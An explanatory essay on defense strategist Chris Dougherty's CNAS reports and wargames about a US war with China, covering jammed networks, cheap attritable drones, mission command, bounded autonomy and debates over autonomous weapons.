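# Chris Dougherty on autonomy and human-machine teaming in a war with China

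## Who Dougherty is and the military problem he wants to solve

Chris Dougherty is an American defense strategist who helped write the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon document that made deterring China and Russia the top priority of US military planning. Between 2019 and 2023 he published a series of reports at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on how US forces could lose a war against either country and what they should change to avoid losing.

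Part of his answer is uncrewed systems, which are vehicles and aircraft with no person aboard (older documents say "unmanned"). Many have some autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. Others do not, such as an aircraft that a pilot on the ground steers through a satellite link, and the pilot can no longer steer it if the link fails. Dougherty expects the links to fail, and he thinks cheap uncrewed systems with some autonomy would help US forces keep fighting when they do. But he considers the judgment of American personnel a bigger advantage, and he writes far more about information and command than about robots. He made most of his arguments about autonomy between 2019 and 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

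Dougherty was an airborne infantryman in the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment from 1997 to 2000, according to C4ISRNET's *Chris Dougherty*, a conference biography. He later worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another think tank. LittleSis' *Christopher Dougherty* reports that he contributed there to *AirSea Battle*, a study of how the Navy and Air Force might fight together, and supported wargames on the kind of threat he later wanted to rename. From 2014 to 2018, he worked in the Pentagon's policy office for strategy and force development, according to Defense One's *Author Archive*. He wrote major sections of the 2018 strategy and developed the wargames and analysis that informed it.

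At CNAS he helped lead the Gaming Lab and ran a project on "a new American way of war", which CNAS (2019) introduced that March and which continued at least until CNAS's *Buying Time* (2023), his report on logistics. CNAS now lists him as a former senior fellow and names no later post. (He is easy to confuse with George Dougherty, who, as ARI's *George Dougherty* notes, wrote *Beast in the Machine*, a book about robotics, AI and war.)

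### A quick war close to China

Dougherty set out the problem in the first report of the series, CNAS's *Why America Needs a New Way of War* (2019). By a "way of war" he means the mental framework, partly unspoken, behind a country's military strategy and operations. The American one took shape after the 1991 Gulf War, and he thinks it rests on assumptions that held against Iraq and Yugoslavia but don't hold against a great power. This is how he explains why the United States could lose despite having by far the strongest armed forces in the world.

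In the losing scenario, China spends years preparing, then quickly seizes something it wants before the United States or its allies can respond. Strategists call this a fait accompli. China then offers to negotiate while threatening to escalate, and Washington has to choose between accepting the result and starting a much larger war to reverse it. Meanwhile, China attacks the vulnerable points on which US operations depend, so that it never has to face the whole American military in what Dougherty calls a "fair fight". He attributes the same approach to Russia.

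Dougherty considers two responses and finds both weak. The United States could threaten to escalate, but China could escalate too, with nuclear weapons or by other means, so the threat may not be believable. The United States could instead give up ground at first and return later in strength, but that might break up the coalition it needs and would leave it bargaining from a poor position.

In *More than Half the Battle*, Dougherty (2021) gives several reasons why China would keep such a war small. A total war would carry a high risk of nuclear attack. A local war matters more to China than to the United States, which may persuade Americans to stay out. Near its own coast, China can fight under the cover of its land-based missiles and air defenses. Its leaders can also command their forces over relatively secure landlines, while US forces thousands of miles from home need satellites.

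To win quickly, China would want to hit US bases and command posts at once, but many of those are in other countries, and an attack on bases in Japan might bring Japan fully into the war. In the CNAS wargames, the players on the Chinese side (the "red team") deliberated at length over whether to take that risk. Dougherty wants US planners to make that decision harder still, for instance by spreading command systems among allies.

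### Time instead of closed zones

The Pentagon usually calls the problem anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), meaning weapons and methods that keep an opponent out of a region or limit what it can do there. In CNAS's *Moving Beyond A2/AD* (December 2020), Dougherty argued that the next defense strategy should drop the term.

Dougherty complained that the term A2/AD was vague, calling it an intellectual "junk drawer" into which analysts had thrown nearly every Chinese and Russian threat. Admiral John Richardson, then the head of the US Navy, had made a similar objection in 2016. He said some people used the term for a family of technologies, others for a strategy, and others for a zone that forces could enter only at extreme peril. Dougherty's second complaint has more bearing on what the Pentagon buys. Planners draw A2/AD as red bubbles on a map, which encourages them to divide the ocean into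 places where US forces can and can't go. Dougherty thinks China can't close an area in this way, but can make it riskier and make a US response slower and more costly.

His replacement is "exploiting temporal advantage". China is weaker than the United States worldwide, and weaker still once American allies join in. It therefore needs a period of local superiority long enough to take its objective and end the war on good terms. Dougherty pictures this period as a window, which China opens by attacking information and command and keeps open by attacking US movement in the region and fuel, munitions and transport. As American strength builds up, China uses strategic threats or attacks, for example on critical infrastructure or, in the extreme case, with nuclear weapons, to end the fighting before the United States can undo China's gains.

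This may be no tidier than A2/AD. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the idea is "extremely broad" by itself, and its categories overlap. For example, a cyberattack that stops tanker aircraft from refueling fighters on their way to the Pacific belongs under both information and logistics. But planners could use the idea to judge a weapon or a base by how much it shortens China's period of advantage, which a count of each side's ships and missiles doesn't measure.

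By that measure, when a force can fight matters as much as how strong it is. A squadron that arrives after China has taken its objective and offered talks has a much harder job than one that was there on the first day. Dougherty therefore favors combat-ready forces stationed in the region, long-range strike to support them, and supply and command networks that keep working under attack.

If risk rises by degrees, there is a use for weapons that are good enough to operate at acceptable risk in safer areas and also cheap and plentiful enough to send into more dangerous ones, where there is more to gain. Their purpose is harder to see on a map of open and closed zones. Such weapons are now called *attritable*, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them in combat, though they may return and fly again. Leaving out the crew helps, since nobody aboard can die, but it doesn't make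 an aircraft attritable, because some large surveillance drones cost as much as a fighter jet.

### How the attack on information works

Dougherty calls the attacks that open the window "information degradation/command disruption." China first damages the systems that gather and carry information, which disrupts the decisions of the people who rely on them. Most of the detail comes from his 2021 report, which combines published research on Chinese and Russian military thinking with what red teams did in the games.

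US forces far from home use satellites to communicate, navigate, find targets and control uncrewed aircraft. The red teams' most common method was also the cheapest way to attack a communications satellite: aiming radio noise at it from the ground so that it can't pick up its users' signals. They also sent false GPS signals to push guided weapons off course, in some cases toward hospitals or schools to create a propaganda victory, and used lasers to blind imaging satellites over the areas where their own forces were moving. They were reluctant to blow satellites up, and no team physically attacked a GPS satellite.

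Red teams broke into the computers of US Transportation Command, which moves forces and supplies around the world. Many of its networks are unclassified, and contractors with weak security have trusted access to them. Even a small intrusion also makes people stop trusting what their screens show. The Chinese teams also attacked undersea cables where they come ashore. Taiwan, Japan, Guam and Hawaii often lost their cable internet and had to fall back on satellite links, which carry less data, are easier to disrupt, and were also under attack.

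Forces on the move depend on radio. Red teams jammed US communications and radars, and they used US transmissions to locate ships as targets for long-range missiles.

Together, these attacks first wear down a commander's awareness. She no longer knows for certain where her own units are, let alone the enemy's, and she has reason to doubt the reports she does get. Decisions slow down while people check information, and orders may not arrive. In the games, successful jamming broke the US force into small groups, often from a single service. These groups could talk only as far as line-of-sight radio reached and fought with whatever weapons they had, while the other side held the initiative.

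This is also the point at which a remotely piloted aircraft loses contact with its pilot, which makes autonomy attractive. But neither China nor Russia managed to cut off US communications completely, and one player said the spectrum is too broad for anyone to jam every frequency all the time. Dougherty's remedies depend on some communications surviving. He wants forces that can work with patchy links and improvised local networks, which is less demanding than working with no links at all.

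### What the wargames found, and how far to trust them

Dougherty and his CNAS colleagues ran more than ten wargames over 18 months, all set around 2030. More than eight involved conflicts in the Indo-Pacific, mostly over Taiwan, and covered campaigns lasting several days to several weeks. The pandemic pushed the games online, which helped because the organizers could control precisely what each team could see and whom it could talk to.

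Losses in the Pacific games typically exceeded the estimated ship and aircraft losses of the United States and Japan combined at Coral Sea and Midway, the 1942 carrier battles. Losses were high even when communications worked, because each side could then find and hit the other at long range. A team gained a very large advantage if it could confuse its opponent while keeping some order in its own forces. The Chinese or Russian team held that advantage in nearly every scenario where the US team fought according to current concepts. Most red teams opened with much the same sequence of attacks, and the US team usually didn't recover once it fell behind.

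The recurring script is the most persuasive part. When different players in different scenarios keep attacking the same weak points, those weak points are probably real, and a planner would be foolish to ignore them. But nobody can work out the odds of defeat from ten games with varying rules and assumptions, and the losses in those games depend on how well the organizers assumed each weapon works.

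Dougherty acknowledges other limits, mostly in his notes. The games stop after the opening days or weeks. Americans played the Chinese officers, and he suspects they showed restraint in space partly because they hoped China wouldn't wreck the orbits everyone uses. The games were also limited to what players thought of doing. Few knew much about space, and the players who proposed attacking the other side's ability to track objects in orbit were the space experts. He also notes that the games included no physical attacks on data centers, though he thinks the Pentagon should expect them.

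Dougherty is not a China specialist either, and he reads no Mandarin. This matters more now than it did in 2021. In *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, Morris (2026) draws on dozens of unclassified wargames, and he played the red team in many of them. He complains that the Chinese military texts a red team needs are out of date or disappearing. China tightened its rules on publishing military information again in February 2025. Morris says it is largely unknown from open sources how autonomous systems and AI fit into Chinese campaign plans. An analyst without good texts tends to assume that China would do what an American would do.

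The CNAS team's only check on the games that didn't depend on players was a computer model. The team ran it thousands of times to see whether key results were flukes and to try out other ways of commanding forces. But the model covered only a Russian attack in the Baltic region, and it focused on finding and targeting ground forces. The Pacific results had no comparable check, so the evidence that Dougherty's remedies would work against China is weaker than the evidence that current methods would fail.

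CNAS's *Dangerous Straits* (2022), which Dougherty wrote with Stacie Pettyjohn and Becca Wasser, describes a later game about a war over Taiwan set in 2027. China didn't get the swift victory it hoped for. Neither side felt it had lost, and the three writers expected neither to have the advantage after the first week. This was a single game played at a higher level of decision-making, so it doesn't refute the earlier ones, but it does suggest that China could win the opening fight over information and still face a long war. An American force that relied on cheap, losable aircraft would then need enough of them, and enough factories, to last well beyond the few weeks that the 2021 games covered.

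## What he wants uncrewed and autonomous systems to do

In 2021 Dougherty proposed that US forces aim for what he called *degradation dominance*. They would fight well enough with damaged networks and would damage China's networks in proportion. Both sides would know less than they wanted to, and the side that coped better would have the advantage. This goal is more modest than the Pentagon's usual one, which is to protect its networks better or build stronger ones so that US forces once again know far more than their opponent. Dougherty thinks China is too capable to let that happen and that the attempt would be ruinously expensive. Cheap drones and automation are part of how he wants US forces to cope with damaged networks.

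### Learning to fight in the dark

Dougherty's precedent is night fighting. The Japanese navy was better at it than the US Navy early in the Second World War, and US opponents in Korea and Vietnam often fought after dark to escape American aircraft and artillery. To fix this after Vietnam, the Pentagon bought night-vision equipment, but it also changed its doctrine, organization and training. Since the Gulf War, US forces have preferred to fight at night. Their opponents have had to choose between fighting by day under American airpower and fighting at night against forces that are better at it.

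Dougherty wants to give China a similar choice. If China attacks US networks, it has to fight in conditions that US forces have trained for, and it invites attacks on its own networks. If it holds back, the US networks keep working. Either way, Chinese planners should be less confident that a quick opening attack would succeed, and he hopes this doubt will deter them.

The comparison works well for training, but jamming, unlike darkness, doesn't affect both sides equally. China has buried fiber-optic lines and backup command posts, so the United States would have to act to disrupt China's networks too. *AirSea Battle*, a study Dougherty had contributed to years earlier, envisioned widespread strikes on those networks, many deep inside the mainland. By 2021 Dougherty thought American leaders would rightly be reluctant to do that early in a war. He would rather have Washington announce in advance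 that it will respond proportionately to any attack on its own networks, and show that it can do so in less escalatory ways than bombing.

The riskiest part of his policy is that it would allow attacks on any system that took part, even where China has mixed its conventional and nuclear forces. He replies that the risk exists anyway, because Chinese planners already assume the United States would attack their networks. He may be right, but a Chinese commander who expected an attack on a shared system still couldn't tell during the attack whether the nuclear forces were the real target.

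### Tight and loose operations

Dougherty calls the current American way of running a battle "tight". Suppose a fighter pilot spots a target that an Army missile unit could hit. The request goes up through the Air Force's chain of command to a joint headquarters and back down through the Army's. Staff plan air attacks in a 72-hour cycle, using precise data from a few excellent sensors. In a "loose" operation, the pilot asks the missile unit directly, over whatever radio link works, and the data only have to be good enough. One commander is still in overall charge, but she states her intent and leaves more of the execution to her subordinates, which the military calls mission command. A loose force wastes more and may lose more equipment, but it can act much faster.

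Dougherty contrasts this with an idea popular in the Pentagon, "connecting every sensor to every shooter". It was a focus of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the effort to link sensors and weapons across the armed services. In principle, any radar or drone could then pass a target to whichever weapon suits it best. Dougherty finds the idea compelling, but it needs constant long-range connections, and China would jam those or trace the signals back to whoever sent them. Chinese hackers who got into such a network could also learn in detail what forces the United States had in the region and how it had arranged them.

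This problem is acute for the Navy, which wants to spread its ships out so they are harder to find but also wants them to share targeting data. Sharing data over long distances requires powerful radio links, which China can disrupt or use to find the ships.

Dougherty criticizes the slogan but says his own network would also connect every sensor to every shooter. A few special aircraft already translate between otherwise incompatible radio systems. He would spread that function across many vehicles, ships and aircraft. Data could then travel in short hops and take another path when a jammer blocked one, so the network wouldn't depend on any single link. But each hop is still a radio transmission that someone might detect, so his objection also applies to his own design, though less strongly. The risk of detection depends largely on how much data the units need to send.

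Autonomy can reduce how much drones rely on a radio link, as Dougherty illustrates with two fictional scenes set in Latvia in 2030. In the first, Russian troops jam an American company, and its four small drones stop sending video and responding to commands. In the second, set after his reforms, the drones fly themselves and send only the changes in what they see. They pass this data among themselves in short bursts until it gets through. The company commander sees moving symbols on a stored 3D map instead of live video. The scenes aren't evidence that the technology works, but they show why Dougherty wants drones that can fly themselves and pick out what matters in their own images. Such drones need to send and receive much less by radio.

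### A loose strike from start to finish

American players in the CNAS wargames had the most trouble hitting large numbers of moving targets protected by heavy air defenses, such as the vehicles of Chinese troops who have landed on Taiwan. No single vehicle is worth much, and the vehicles are scattered among decoys, jammers and missile batteries that can shoot down both aircraft and incoming weapons. In a tight operation, analysts combine several kinds of intelligence to pinpoint a target, and planners then assign it a precise and expensive weapon. By that time the vehicle may have moved.

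Dougherty describes the players' loose method as starting with expendable drones and sensors left on the ground, which roughly located a whole group of vehicles. The players marked off the area as a "kill box" and blanketed it with fairly cheap weapons such as cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. They expected to lose some drones and waste some weapons on empty ground, but calculated that the volume of fire would more than make up for the losses and waste.

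Dougherty also wants the Pentagon to try repeating such attacks in a quick cycle. He takes the idea from special operations forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, who used what they found in one raid to plan the next.

An area attack on Taiwan could kill the people the United States had come to defend, and at sea Chinese forces can hide among civilian traffic. Dougherty says the rules of engagement must keep loose targeting from causing excessive civilian harm. He says they could be less restrictive than in the wars after 2001 but should still limit commanders. His reasons are military as well as moral, since the Chinese and Russian teams publicized and exaggerated civilian deaths to weaken allied support for the war. But he doesn't say how sure a commander must be that a kill box is clear of civilians, or how she would check when her communications links are down. The method saves time partly by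 not identifying each target, which makes that check harder.

Players kept tighter control over attacks on fixed targets inside China and over hypersonic missiles, which are scarce. Dougherty concludes that the advantage will go to the side that can switch between the two methods, or use both at once.

### What the simulation tested

The best quantitative evidence for loose operations comes from the Baltic computer model, which the defense analysis firm Group W ran for Dougherty's 2021 report. In the model, simulated units follow rules and chance affects outcomes. The team ran it many times and compared the spread of results for three setups. One had tight control and communications, one was loose in both, and one mixed the two.

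Both looser setups found a larger share of the enemy's forces than the tight one, and their results varied less from run to run. They also delivered a larger share of their weapons to moving targets. The looser setups had little advantage against fixed targets such as ports and airfields. This makes sense, because fixed targets stay in place while a slow, careful plan is prepared.

Even the tight force still delivered most of its weapons in the model. The scale on Dougherty's chart for moving targets runs only from 86 to 97 percent of weapons delivered. For fixed targets it runs from 97.5 to 99.5 percent, which left almost no room for improvement. These results are much less severe than those of the wargames, where US teams often lost control of the battle altogether.

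The simulated targets were in Latvia, but Dougherty thinks the broad pattern would hold, "with obvious caveats", for Chinese transports and troops around Taiwan, because both cases involve many moving targets in cluttered surroundings. However, a network of short-range links needs places to put its relays, and the western Pacific has fewer of them than the Baltic countryside.

The model varied who could talk to whom and who could direct whose weapons, but not how much the machines could do by themselves. That is a more serious limit for the argument about machines. The chart of which platforms delivered the weapons includes bombers, fighters, submarine-launched missiles and Army rockets, but the only drone on it is the MQ-9, a large aircraft that a crew flies remotely. The simulation therefore supports a looser command structure, but it can't show whether cheap autonomous drones would add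 anything.

### Relays, jammer hunters and cable guards

Dougherty has several other jobs for uncrewed systems, including relaying communications. When satellite links failed in the games, both sides used long-endurance drones and other aircraft as makeshift relays. Most military radio needs a clear line between sender and receiver. An aircraft at high altitude can reach far over the horizon, so a chain of them can cover a long distance. Dougherty would add tankers, transport aircraft, ships and ground stations to the chain. It would carry less data than satellites and wouldn't cover the globe, but it would be a useful backup. Relays have to transmit, which helps an enemy find them, so there is a good case for using uncrewed ones.

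Dougherty also wants teams of crewed aircraft and drones to hunt jammers. A jammer is hard to find while it is silent, so the team would provoke it into transmitting and then attack it with weapons that home in on the signal. The crewed aircraft would manage the hunt from a relatively safe distance while several drones and smart munitions went in. The drones would be closest to the jammer, where they are most likely to lose contact with the crew, so they would probably need more autonomy than a relay does.

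He also suggests that the United States and its allies explore using uncrewed undersea vehicles and other automated systems to guard communications cables. If attackers strike near the shore, as they did in the games, the machines might not have to patrol much open ocean. Seawater blocks most radio signals, which makes undersea vehicles hard to find but also hard to communicate with. In *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), on a wargame about submarine drones in a conflict over Taiwan, the Atlantic Council found that long-range undersea drones can stay out longer than aerial ones and are less exposed to missiles, but they are much slower, and commanders can't give them new orders as quickly. These drawbacks seem tolerable for a machine watching a fixed stretch of cable, but much less so for one chasing a fleet.

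Dougherty also suggests adding what the Army's existing small drones see to the wider picture of the battle. The drones usually send that information only to the unit that launched them, which he considers an enormous waste.

### Cheap enough to lose

The CNAS games repeatedly showed a demand for affordable uncrewed aircraft that could scout, strike, jam and relay messages inside defended airspace. Dougherty urged the Air Force to speed up work on low-cost attritable aircraft to meet it. He also warned against what the Pentagon calls "requirements creep", because players kept wanting to equip each aircraft for many missions, which would make it too expensive to lose.

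An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade. Suppose the Air Force has $600 million. A simple drone with one kind of equipment costs $3 million, and a loaded one with four kinds and better protection costs $10 million. A raid takes 20 drones. The defenses shoot down a fifth of the simple drones on each raid, but only a tenth of the loaded ones. The last column assumes that one loaded drone can do the work of two simple ones, so a raid takes only ten loaded drones.

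| | Simple | Loaded | Loaded, doing the work of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones bought | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Drones lost per raid | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of losses per raid | $12 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Raids possible at once on the first day | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Raids before too few drones remain | 46 | 21 | 51 |

The middle column is the case Dougherty fears. The loaded drone survives better, but each raid costs more and the fleet runs out after fewer than half as many raids. The last column shows that extra equipment can be the better buy over a long war if one drone really does replace two others. Even then, the simple fleet can fly more raids on the first day, and Dougherty puts great weight on the opening days. So he has good reason to ask for discipline in adding equipment, but the test should be the cost of completing a mission rather than the price of one aircraft.

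Replacing lost drones would also be difficult. In *Buying Time*, his 2023 CNAS report on logistics, Dougherty expects US forces near China to operate for weeks with minimal support. If so, most of the drones they plan to lose would have to be in the region before the war starts, along with their fuel and parts. The executive summary calls for more transport aircraft, ships and trucks but doesn't mention uncrewed ones. It also recommends using artificial intelligence to help manage supplies. When networks fail and units can't request what they need, logisticians have to send supplies based on predicted demand, and better data and models would improve those predictions.

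### Whose drones should defend Taiwan?

*Dangerous Straits*, the 2022 CNAS report that Dougherty co-wrote, recommends "attritable" capabilities for Taiwan. For the United States, its summary recommends long-range precision weapons and undersea capabilities. The wargame behind the report doesn't show whether cheap American drones would have changed the result. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win*, a participant said the game wasn't geared to test individual platforms.

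*Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2026), a later CNAS study, makes a fuller case for supplying Taiwan with the cheapest drones. It proposes a four-layer defense against a Chinese landing. In the outermost layer, starting about 80 kilometers from Taiwan's coast, long-range aerial, surface and underwater drones would damage ships and use up their defensive missiles. From 40 kilometers to 5, sea mines would slow the landing craft and make them easier targets for drones that explode on impact. Short-range drones would attack over the last 5 kilometers and on the beaches. The drones would have to keep working under heavy radio and GPS jamming, and Taiwan would need air defenses to stop China from controlling the sky above them.

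Much of this supports Dougherty. His case for cheap drones rested on wargames, but Pettyjohn and Campbell can cite four years of war in Ukraine, where small drones operate despite jamming and destroy tanks, and uncrewed boats have sunk large Russian warships. They also agree with him that equipment isn't enough, and warn that even a large drone arsenal is of little use without clear doctrine and hard training. Their own plan is a starting concept that they say needs testing.

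The word "hellscape" comes from Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, who said in June 2024 that he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed systems to buy time for other forces to arrive. This fits Dougherty's idea that China needs to win within a limited time. But Pettyjohn and Campbell are more skeptical about the American role. They point out that unless US troops are stationed on Taiwan, American drones would have to fly farther than Taiwanese ones, so they would cost more and there would be fewer of them.

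Dougherty's warning about requirements creep doesn't answer this objection. The Air Force can leave a second sensor off a drone, but the drone still needs enough range to reach its target. The objection matters most for the loose strike, which depends on large numbers of expendable systems. It matters less for relaying messages, where a few long-endurance aircraft could be worth their price. If Pettyjohn and Campbell are right, Taiwan should supply most of the very cheap attack drones. American drones would be fewer and more expensive, and US commanders would have to be more careful about losing them than Dougherty hoped in 2021.

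## Which decisions he leaves to people

Dougherty gave his clearest account of how people and machines should share the work in a May 2020 online discussion with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. He said machines are good at recognizing patterns on a large scale, while people are good at making rapid decisions within that structure (CNAS transcript, *Virtual Panel Discussion on Emerging Concepts in Joint Command and Control*, 2020). He expected the advantage to go to the side that found "the right mixture of technology and humanity".

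Dougherty credits people with speed, which is odd because a computer can react much faster than anyone. He presumably means decisions in confusing situations, where an experienced commander can act before she has the full picture.

### Why he would spend the money on people

An audience member asked how the Pentagon should split scarce money between adaptable personnel and smart machines. Dougherty said he would probably "put most of my money toward the people". His research looked about ten years ahead, and he didn't expect AI systems to be as capable by around 2030 as the Pentagon might wish. Until then, success would depend heavily on human decisions.

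He also thinks the United States already has better people for this kind of war. Chinese military writers complain that their junior officers don't take the initiative, and he considers that very hard to fix. But he thinks the American services fight next to each other more than they fight together. Suppose a Navy officer can see a target and an Army officer has the missile that can reach it. A radio link lets the Navy officer ask for the shot, but the Army officer also has to trust her judgment, which is unlikely if the two have never trained together.

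Dougherty and Work agreed that people matter more than machines. Work said that if a commander always presses the "I believe" button when an algorithm recommends something, the Pentagon doesn't need the commander. He wanted commanders to weigh the recommendation against their own experience. He also wanted every exercise to include a skilled team attacking the network, with no "resets" to restore communications and start again.

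Later in the discussion, Dougherty said that if the Pentagon had to make deep cuts, he would protect its investments in resilient information systems and accept some loss of forces and personnel. This fits his preference for spending on "people" over decision-making algorithms if the money goes to training people well rather than to having more of them. A network that survives jamming also gives a commander information to judge, whereas an algorithm might replace her judgment. The two answers still conflict somewhat, because a smaller force has fewer units free to train. Work pointed out that nearly all the ready units were already deployed.

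### Mission command against central control

Dougherty bases his case for leaving decisions to people on mission command, the style of command he wants for loose operations. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that enemy reinforcements can't reach a port. The enemy crosses the river somewhere else, and the radios are dead. Unless the captain knows the purpose of the order, he may stay at the bridge instead of moving to block the new crossing. Dougherty's historical example is the Battle of France in 1940, when German units moved much faster than the French could respond.

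US doctrine prefers mission command, but Dougherty thinks American forces have lost the habit of using it. Satellite links and live video let senior commanders direct small units from the other side of the world, a practice nicknamed the "10,000-mile screwdriver". Even if those links survived in a war with China, commanders who used them to manage every detail would slow operations down.

China is moving in the other direction. Its theater commands answer directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping leads, and it is investing in AI and automation to speed up decisions, prevent errors and reduce the load on commanders. This is partly because its leaders doubt those commanders. Xi has complained of "five incapables": some officers can't judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Central control lets China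 script the opening of a war, much as a football coach plans the first few plays.

Dougherty's best argument against copying this system is geographical. China can send orders over its own landlines, but a US force that relied on detailed orders from a distant headquarters would need the links that China plans to attack first.

That explains why mission command suits the United States, but it doesn't show that mission command beats central control. In the CNAS wargames, the scripted Chinese attacks usually worked. Americans played the Chinese officers and didn't have the weaknesses Xi described, so the games couldn't test whether real Chinese units would struggle when events departed from the script.

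Dougherty also concedes that under mission command, units acting on their own initiative can win their own battles without helping to win the war. In early 1918, for example, German forces had a great deal of success on the western front, but it served no clear strategic purpose and the offensive petered out.

Work offered a partial answer from the Battle of Britain in 1940. British radar stations and observers reported to a central headquarters, which combined their reports into a single picture of the incoming raids. The commander told everyone which attack mattered most and left much of the execution to the fighter sectors. But the British sent those reports over telephone lines on their own soil, so their position was closer to China's than to that of a US force in the western Pacific. If the shared picture doesn't reach American units, each may act sensibly on a different understanding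 of the battle.

Dougherty would not delegate everything. He expects real commanders to keep direct control of scarce weapons and of strikes on Chinese or Russian territory, as the wargame players did. A captain who has lost contact with headquarters can't know whether another unit needs the missile more, or whether the president is trying to keep the war from spreading.

### What machines do for the captain

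Because Dougherty prefers human judgment, he wants more automation at the front. In the loose operations he favors, junior commanders take over work that headquarters staffs now do, such as coordinating with other units and deciding which weapon should hit which target. Staffs work in the rear partly because they can concentrate there, and a pilot dodging missiles can't also do a staff's work. Dougherty rejects giving each front-line commander a miniature staff, so he says these tasks "will have to happen automatically". He wants the Pentagon to run experiments on whether AI and more autonomous equipment can let small units use drones and other services' weapons without distracting them from the fight.

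In the executive summary of his 2021 report, Dougherty recommends "bounded autonomy" as one way to reduce mental load and speed up decisions. He doesn't define the phrase or use it in the body of the report. It usually means that a machine may act on its own within limits that people have set. Those limits matter a great deal, because they determine whether a drone may choose only its route or also its target.

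His second story about Latvia in 2030, in which the drones fly themselves, comes closest to an illustration. An American captain leads her company into the town of Rēzekne alongside Latvian troops. About 50 Russian operatives are stirring up protests there in the hope of trapping NATO soldiers. The Americans know this and are using the company as bait. Once the Russians reveal themselves, other forces can track them and the Latvian authorities may be able to arrest them.

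The machines in the story mostly collect and move information. The drones keep the captain's map up to date. When the Russians start jamming, other equipment shows her which frequencies they are using and roughly where the jammers are. Before the operation, bots imitated the soldiers' usual online activity so that a sudden silence wouldn't warn the Russians.

People decide what to do with the information and which risks to take. The captain's superior decides to set the trap, using an idea from her thesis at West Point. The captain has to let a stone-throwing mob close in on her company, because reacting too early would spoil the plan. Her platoon leaders see the same map and pull back to a better position. The drones show that the mob has split into three, but a Latvian officer tells her that many of its members are Russian and that a crowd of grandmothers banging pots and pans has stopped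 one group.

Dougherty's story leaves out the hardest case, in which a machine decides to attack someone. The company normally has armed robotic vehicles but leaves them behind so as not to alert the Russians. Elsewhere in the report he calls for experiments with "increasingly autonomous" weapons, so he doesn't rule out giving an armed machine more freedom, but he never says how much.

### When a machine can't wait for a person

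Work thought some decisions had to be made faster than people can make them. In the CNAS discussion, he said that cyber defenses must detect an attack and start fighting it "without any human intervention", because people can't keep up with an attack that a machine generates. He also described research on electronic warfare systems that could respond to unfamiliar signals and find usable frequencies in real time.

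Most of this fits Dougherty's proposals. He assumes that China has already broken into US networks and will do so more often in a war. His model for coping is the file-sharing network, where algorithms separate trustworthy users and data from malicious ones, and no person could approve each judgment. But "fighting back" could also mean damaging a Chinese network. Dougherty wants such US attacks to be proportionate, so political leaders would have to decide beforehand what the software may attack and how far it may go.

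Autonomous weapons are more difficult for him. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that fully autonomous weapons are necessary to help defend Taiwan where jamming makes communication impossible. Once someone activates these weapons, they can complete a mission without human intervention. The study notes that drones in Ukraine had become less effective since late summer 2024 as jamming and other defenses improved, and it predicts that Chinese defenses will have a similar effect. The weapons would have to apply the laws of war by themselves when people could not control them.

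Dougherty's best reply is that his wargames suggested communication is rarely impossible. A person can approve or cancel a drone's attack over a link much too poor for live video.

He could also reply that a machine deciding alone is easier to fool, although he makes this argument only about US adversaries. China and Russia are developing automated systems to interpret the battlefield and speed up decisions, sometimes with minimal human oversight. Dougherty wants US deception to focus on these systems. Decoys or false data could lead an algorithm to a bad decision, and commanders who found out might stop trusting it even when it was right.

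China could do the same to American weapons. In the wargames, Chinese teams filled the Taiwan Strait with decoys and derelict ships to confuse US targeting. The Belfer Center acknowledges that intelligence from Chinese exercises doesn't provide enough data to train autonomous weapons for a large war, so developers would also have to use artificial data, which might not match how Chinese forces behave.

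These replies are fairly convincing for drones that scout or relay messages, but weaker for a drone crossing the strait to attack a moving ship. If it loses contact in the last few minutes, it can turn back, circle until the link returns, or attack. Someone has to choose before launch, and Dougherty doesn't say which he would prefer. China can defeat drones that turn back by jamming alone, while drones that attack may have to tell a ferry carrying troops from one carrying passengers.

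A workable definition of bounded autonomy would therefore have to specify where the drone may attack, for how long, what kinds of target it may hit and what it does when it loses contact. People would still make those decisions, but before anyone knew what the drone would find.

There is less disagreement about a blockade, which the Belfer Center considers China's most likely strategy. Its study predicts that US leaders, worried about escalation, would limit autonomous weapons in a blockade to jobs such as collecting intelligence or laying smart mines. Commanders in Dougherty's games kept similarly tight control over sensitive strikes.

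### The 2020 forecast in 2026

The period covered by Dougherty's forecast ends in about four years. AI has advanced enormously since 2020, especially at reading and writing text and computer code. This progress strengthens Work's case about cyber defense, since attacking and defending a network largely involves code. It is much weaker evidence about whether a cheap drone can recognize a camouflaged vehicle through smoke, using a small onboard computer and no outside connection.

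The Belfer Center listed batteries and onboard computing among the obstacles, and judged that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan were at least five years from fielding. That would be about 2030 at the earliest, close to Dougherty's date. This is also a forecast, though, and the rapid progress of the past two years may have made it outdated.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 offers evidence from combat, though that evidence concerns people using AI to choose targets, not weapons acting alone. US forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, in striking more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, or more than one every minute and a half. Many people can work at once, so each decision may have taken far longer, but at that pace people are tempted to accept whatever the system suggests.

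One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the cause, including any part AI played, remains unsettled.

If the intelligence was out of date, the people in charge of the decision acted on it without catching the error. That is a problem for Dougherty's confidence in rapid human decisions, whether or not the information came through Maven. But he wants fast, approximate targeting mainly for moving targets, and in his simulation he found little advantage in using it against fixed ones. A school doesn't move, so his approach would have left time to check the intelligence.

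The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

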